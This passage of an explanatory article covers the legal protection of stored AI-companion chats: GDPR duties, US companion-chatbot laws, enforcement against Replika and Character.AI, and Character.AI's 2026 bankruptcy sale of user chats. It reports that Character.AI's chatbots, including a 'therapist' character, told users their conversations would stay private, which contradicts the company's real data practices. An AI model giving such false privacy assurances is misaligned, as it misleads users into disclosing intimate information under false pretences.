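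Police still have to identify a foreign suspect, obtain records from companies in several countries and persuade another government to arrest him. They sometimes succeed. In 2023 Nigeria extradited two brothers to the United States over the sextortion of Jordan DeMay, a Michigan teenager who killed himself, and a judge later sentenced each of them to 17 and a half years in prison. Investigators are much less likely to make that effort when the case involves a few hundred dollars and a threat that nobody carried out. Even in the Vastaamo case, which had thousands of victims and a known offender, Finnish police were looking for him after his conviction became final.

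## Laws on companies, and the sale of Character.AI's chats

If the company behind the app that Ruth, the invented teacher, uses has erased her old chats, nobody can steal them from the company, buy them or demand them in court. European data protection law comes closest to requiring this, because it limits why a company may keep intimate records and for how long. Most American companion-chatbot laws address other dangers, such as suicide and harm to children, so when Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026, the future of its users' chats depended largely on the wording of a privacy policy and on what a judge would let a buyer do.

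### Duties that apply to stored chats

The main European law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept in nearly the same form after leaving the EU. It requires a company to collect personal data for a stated purpose, keep only what that purpose requires, and erase the data or make it anonymous once the purpose has ended. If Ruth's app stores her messages so that Theo can remember her, the company can't simply start using them to choose advertisements.

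The GDPR does not set a specific number of days that a company may keep personal data. A companion AI company can argue that it needs Ruth's chats for as long as she has an account, but it would have more trouble justifying keeping them three years after she last opened the app.

Information about health, sex life or sexual orientation gets extra protection, and a companion company will normally need a user's explicit consent to store it. Regulators have read this category broadly. In 2021 Norway's regulator fined the gay dating app Grindr 65 million kroner for sharing data with advertisers without valid consent. It treated the mere fact that someone used the app as sensitive. If the same reasoning applies to companion apps, a subscription to an "AI girlfriend" service might count as information about someone's sex life, even if no chats left the company.

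*Deletion.* Under the GDPR, Ruth can ask the company to erase her data, and it normally has a month to respond. It can refuse in some cases, such as when it needs the data for a legal claim. Her request won't cover screenshots on her husband's phone, because the GDPR doesn't apply to what people do with data in their purely private lives. Her husband could also misuse the GDPR's right to a copy of one's data. If he controls Ruth's email account, he could pose as her and ask for every chat.

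Companies must also protect the data with security that suits the risk. A company that discovers a breach has 72 hours to tell the regulator, unless harm to users is unlikely. If the risk to users is high, the company must also tell them without undue delay. A warning gives Ruth time to prepare for a threat, but an email about her companion account could reveal the account to her husband if he reads her messages. She would probably get no warning if he opened the account with her password.

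The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which in privacy cases often means that a company has broken a promise. Many states give residents a right to delete their data and treat data about health and sexual orientation as sensitive, but their laws often exempt small companies. Every state also has a breach-notice law, but many of these cover only certain combinations of data, such as a name with a bank account or Social Security number, so a company might not have to warn anyone about a leak of erotic prompts and email addresses.

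### Enforcement in Italy and Kentucky

In February 2023 Italy's data protection regulator ordered Luka, the San Francisco company that makes Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. Two years later it fined Luka €5 million. The regulator found that when it issued the 2023 order, Luka had not identified a legal basis for how it used people's data, had an inadequate privacy policy and had no system for checking users' ages. The age checks Luka added later still had flaws. The regulator opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its AI model.

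The regulator could act on these violations without waiting for a leak, because Luka had not justified holding intimate conversations. The initial order took effect much sooner than the fine. Neither seems to have fixed the problem across the market, since Rauh and colleagues found similar faults in other companion apps' policies in 2026.

Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026, mainly over harm to children. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) describes the suit's allegations about stored chats. Kentucky says the company failed to get verifiable consent from the parents of children under 13. It also says the company used children's personal and emotional disclosures to improve its AI model and concealed this.

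Character.AI states in its documentation that it trains its models on users' interactions and that this data may contain personal information. The argument over concealment may therefore depend on whether the company told children and parents this clearly enough, in a place they were likely to look.

The Kentucky case would help an adult less. Federal law on children's online privacy requires parental consent only for children under 13, so the clearest data rule in the complaint does not cover Ruth. In Italy, the regulator could ask why Luka was keeping the conversations of a user of any age.

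### What companion-chatbot laws require

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to tell users that they are not talking to a human, to repeat this at least every three hours in a long session, and to have a procedure for detecting and responding to suicidal messages. California's law, SB 243, followed in January 2026 with similar crisis rules and extra protection for users the company knows are minors. Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

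Washington and Oregon passed broadly similar laws in 2026. Utah took a different approach in its 2025 law on mental-health chatbots, which restricts what a company can do with the messages.

| Law | Disclosure, minors and crisis response | Stored data |
|---|---|---|
| New York, in force since November 2025 | Reminders that the companion is not human; a procedure for suicidal messages | No limit on keeping or selling chats |
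| California SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Disclosure, a published crisis procedure, and reminders and limits on sexual content for minors | Annual reports to the state, from July 2027, must leave out personal information |
| Washington and Oregon, from January 2027 | Disclosure, crisis response and protection for minors | No general limit on keeping chats |
| Utah's mental-health chatbot law, in force since May 2025 | Disclosure that the chatbot is AI; limits on advertising | Bans the sale or sharing of identifiable health information and users' messages, with exceptions |

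Only Utah's law does much about the record itself, and it covers chatbots that people would reasonably expect to provide therapy. It might not cover Theo, because Ruth uses him as a boyfriend. None of the five states requires a separate lock on old chats or a test of how an abusive partner could misuse the product.

The crisis rules could lead companies to collect more data about users. To respond to a suicidal message, a company has to detect it, and it may then keep a record of the detection. In a custody dispute, the other parent's lawyer could ask for that record along with the chats. Character.AI gave risk scores to users it had flagged, but it is unclear what the scores measure, and nothing suggests that these laws caused the company to create them.

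A reminder every three hours that Theo isn't human would not help Ruth much either, because she already knows. She would learn more from a short notice that the company keeps her messages and may transfer them if it sells the business.

### How US bankruptcy law treats personal data

A company in bankruptcy usually sells what it owns to pay its creditors. In 2000 the online toy shop Toysmart tried to sell its customer list after promising never to share it. Congress later wrote a rule for such cases. It applies if the company has told customers that it won't transfer their personal information to outsiders, and that policy is still in force on the day it files for bankruptcy. The company can then sell the information in only two situations:

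- The sale is consistent with the privacy policy.
- An independent privacy ombudsman has joined the case, and the court approves the sale after a hearing at which nobody has shown that it would break another law.

A company can therefore avoid most of the difficulty by reserving the right to transfer data if it sells the business. Many privacy policies contain such a clause, and few people who accept one would think of it as permission to sell their erotic chats.

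The ombudsman tells the judge what the policy promised, how much privacy customers could lose and how the court could reduce the damage, but the judge does not have to follow this advice. The rule defines personal information as information that identifies a person or helps someone contact them, such as a name, an email address or a card number. That definition suits a toy shop's customer list, but it gives no extra weight to sensitive content such as a confession about an affair.

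Judges can still approve a sale with conditions, and buyers can offer conditions themselves. After the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in March 2025, the court approved a sale to a non-profit led by one of the company's founders. The buyer agreed to follow 23andMe's privacy policy and to let customers delete their data.

### From bankruptcy to auction

Character.AI's parent company, Character Technologies, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) reproduces a court notice in which the company sought to sell or license nearly everything it owned "free and clear" of other people's claims. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology, which left the app, the brand, the AI models and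 the users' accounts for another buyer.

Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia intervened on 14 October because they wanted any buyer to honour users' opt-outs, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*. On 27 October the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, asked for a privacy ombudsman, and the states supported the request.

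*DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Trustee called Character.AI's privacy policy "ambiguous" in a filing. In parts of the policy, the company warned that it might disclose personal information, and the policy allowed a transfer if somebody bought the company. But when users asked the chatbot whether it would share their conversations, it answered, "Not without your explicit permission."

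Character.AI had updated the policy on 1 July, while it was looking for a buyer. The Trustee wanted the company to produce the earlier versions and show how it had told users about the changes. The date matters because the bankruptcy rule depends on the policy in force when a company files. If the company had added permission to transfer data in July, people who confided in a chatbot in 2024 would have done so under different terms. The changes ConductAtlas recorded are not good evidence that the sale clause was new.

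On 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), which relies on the legal news service MLex. He approved the auction rules on 4 November, and the company published a standard contract for bidders the next day. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the contract contained none of the nine conditions the states had set for anyone taking over the platform and its data.

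On 14 November, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC made the first bid for the app, offering $10 million. The company was registered in Delaware only the day before. It became the "stalking horse", the bidder whose offer sets the minimum for an auction.

Character.AI signed the contract on 16 November, on terms very favourable to the buyer. According to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, the sale required the court to approve the transfer of chats and account data "without requiring any further consent of any third parties", and to find that the buyer was not liable for users' interactions with the chatbots before the sale. Character.AI's promises in the contract about consent and age checks expired on the day the sale closed. The buyer made no promises about privacy after that, and the court could not impose duties on the buyer that it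 had not accepted.

A judge can still refuse to sign such an order or insist on conditions. But the last term might then let Smirks and Pangs withdraw, which would put pressure on a court that also has to get money for the company's creditors.

On 18 November the US Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson as privacy ombudsman. The next day the company asked to keep the identity of the bidder's financial backer secret, arguing that disclosure would reveal an investment strategy. Shannon approved Smirks and Pangs as the first bidder on condition that the company name the backer, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

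The Trustee and the ombudsman then withdrew their objections to the choice of bidder, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. This does not mean they approved the transfer of the chats, because the objections they withdrew were about who would bid first.

The states did not drop theirs. In late November a larger group of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to reject Smirks and Pangs and the terms of the sale. The auction went ahead on 1 December, and Smirks and Pangs won with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other value. The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

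As of 5 December 2026, the court had not approved the sale but had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. The company expected to complete the sale around the end of the month. If Smirks and Pangs drops out, Immersive Holdings can buy the platform.

### The argument over the sale

Character.AI argues that people have misunderstood the deal. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it says that Smirks and Pangs is buying the service to run it, and that the chats are moving so users can keep their accounts and characters. It says the new owner is committed to maintaining its safety and privacy standards. The company has also noted that its policy allows a transfer when somebody buys the business, and that users can delete their accounts or export their data.

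Continuity is a serious argument for including the chats in a sale. Some users have spent years with one character, and if a buyer received the app without the chats, that character would have no record of their history together. If nobody bought the platform, these users might lose both the character and the chats.

The states reply that the contract does not bind the buyer to any of this. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) gives the fullest summary of their case. The sale covers chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Each chat comes with the user's profile, IP address and possibly other location data, plus risk scores if the user was flagged. Some chats are sexually explicit, and in others people told "therapist" characters about self-harm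 or eating disorders.

Under the terms the states saw, the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or delete a user's data on request. It could resell the data or pass it to a related company without telling anyone. The Consumer Federation of America has warned the judge that advertising companies and data brokers could exploit the chats (Rijo, 2026, *What the therapist bot heard*).

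The two sides also disagree about what the company promised. The company told users in its policy, "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". California's privacy law partly supports the company, because transferring data to a business's new owner generally does not count as a sale. The new owner must warn people before making a major change to how it uses the data, and must honour their earlier opt-outs. But laws against deception depend more on what ordinary users would have understood. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says the sale would break federal and Californian law (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*).

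Many users probably relied on what the chatbots said about privacy and never read the policy. In a test by two consumer groups, a Character.AI therapist character wrote, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Jones takes the quotation from the states' first filing. Labelling its characters as fiction gives the company only a weak defence when a therapist character misstates the company's real data practices.

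It is also unclear how far the old policy would bind the new owner. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Smalley that a buyer would have to follow it unless users agreed to a change, though some might agree for a reward. The states say the contract imposes no such duty. Both can be right, because consumer-protection law may require a buyer to follow the policy even if the contract doesn't. A user would then have to wait for a regulator to sue after the buyer had already misused the chats. A condition in the court's order would be much easier to enforce.

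Saubestre thinks customers should at least have to opt in before a company transfers their data. This requirement makes much more sense for dormant accounts than for people who still use the app every day and want their chats transferred. Character.AI has about 12 million monthly users worldwide, but more than 21 million accounts in the United States alone. Even if every active user were American, roughly nine million US accounts would be idle in a typical month. The company's argument for continuity hardly applies to people who have stopped using the app, and the court could order it to erase their chats unless they ask for a transfer.

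### Leaving out the children's chats

The company now says that no accounts belonging to people under 18, or data from those accounts, will go to Smirks and Pangs. This is a major concession if the court makes it part of the order, but it leaves several gaps.

A 13-year-old who claimed to be 20 may still count as an adult, and a 19-year-old's chats from age 15 may count as an adult's. The states asked the court to exclude all chats that people wrote as minors, which is broader than excluding the accounts of people who are minors now. In its announcement, the company also did not say what will happen to the children's chats after the sale. If the bankrupt company keeps them on a server while lawyers settle its debts, they could be less safe than they were before.

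The sale also includes the AI models, which may have learned from children's conversations. Jones argues that the court should pause the sale of the chats and models until it knows where the training data came from. According to the states, Character.AI told the buyer that it has records of the data's origins and of the consents that applied. The FTC has gone further in earlier cases. In 2022 it made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo destroy models built with data from children under 13. It had already imposed a similar order on the photo app Everalbum.

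Destroying the models might be the fairest remedy if the company used the children's chats illegally, but it would do little to prevent blackmail while the conversations were still stored.

### What the sale means for extortion

There is no sign that Smirks and Pangs or Octave Advisors wants to threaten anyone, and a company that needs subscribers has good reason not to. But the sale could raise the risk of extortion by creating more copies of the chats and giving more people access to them. During the handover, the old company, the new one and their contractors may all hold the same chats. If the new owner later resold the chats, users would have no reason to know which company was now responsible for keeping them secure.

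A leak from this database could be unusually useful to a blackmailer because Character.AI's chats, unlike the leaked Chattee and GiMe messages, are attached to user profiles. This could make people easier to identify, depending on what the profiles contain.

Publicity about the auction could also make a bluff more convincing, because a scammer could claim to have bought the recipient's Character.AI chats. Nobody has reported such a scam.

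Users who want their old chats erased have the best chance if they ask before the sale closes, while Character.AI still offers deletion under its own policy. After that, deletion may depend on state law and the new owner's goodwill. Anyone who may need the chats as evidence should save a copy before asking.

### Bankrupt, foreign and very small companies

A bankrupt company that keeps running its service still has to obey state law, protect its users' data and follow children's privacy rules. Bankruptcy freezes most private lawsuits, but a government can usually continue a case to stop illegal conduct, so Kentucky could still seek an order against Character.AI. Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, therefore went too far in calling bankruptcy a chance to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge" (quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*).

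Bankruptcy weakens fines and compensation much more. A state that wins a money judgment has to wait with the other creditors, and a user with a $1,000 claim under California's chatbot law may get very little. Finland's regulator fined the psychotherapy company Vastaamo €608,000 for failing to protect its patients' records and report the breach. By then Vastaamo had been bankrupt for ten months and no longer treated patients, so the fine could hardly deter it.

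Promises about the future are even weaker, because they may lapse when the company that made them closes, unless the buyer adopts them, the court orders them or another law requires them. European users are better protected, because the GDPR will apply directly to Smirks and Pangs if it offers the app in Europe, and an American bankruptcy court can't remove a European regulator's power to act against it.

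A foreign operator may have clear legal duties but little reason to fear penalties for breaking them. The GDPR covers companies anywhere in the world that offer services to people in Europe, so it would apply to a Hong Kong developer like Chattee's if the developer marketed its apps there. But several European regulators have fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, tens of millions of euros in total and have struggled to collect the money. A developer that sells subscriptions through Apple and Google has more to lose, because a regulator can press the app stores to remove its product. Removal would protect future users but leave existing chats on the developer's servers.

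Very small companies may have the fewest duties over the data. California's privacy law generally covers businesses with annual revenue of more than about $26 million, those that trade or share data on at least 100,000 people or households, and those that earn half their revenue that way. A two-person company could store thousands of erotic conversations and fall below all of these thresholds. SB 243 has no size threshold, so the company would have to publish a plan for responding to suicidal messages, but it might have no duty under the privacy law to delete Ruth's chats when she asked.

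The GDPR applies even to a small developer of companion apps, but fines must be proportionate, and a company with no money can't pay one. Regulators might do better to press the larger businesses the developer depends on. A hosting company could require its customers to secure their databases, and an app store could refuse a companion app that has no working delete button. These checks would have to happen before the app is released, because a developer who has leaked everyone's chats can close the company and start another.
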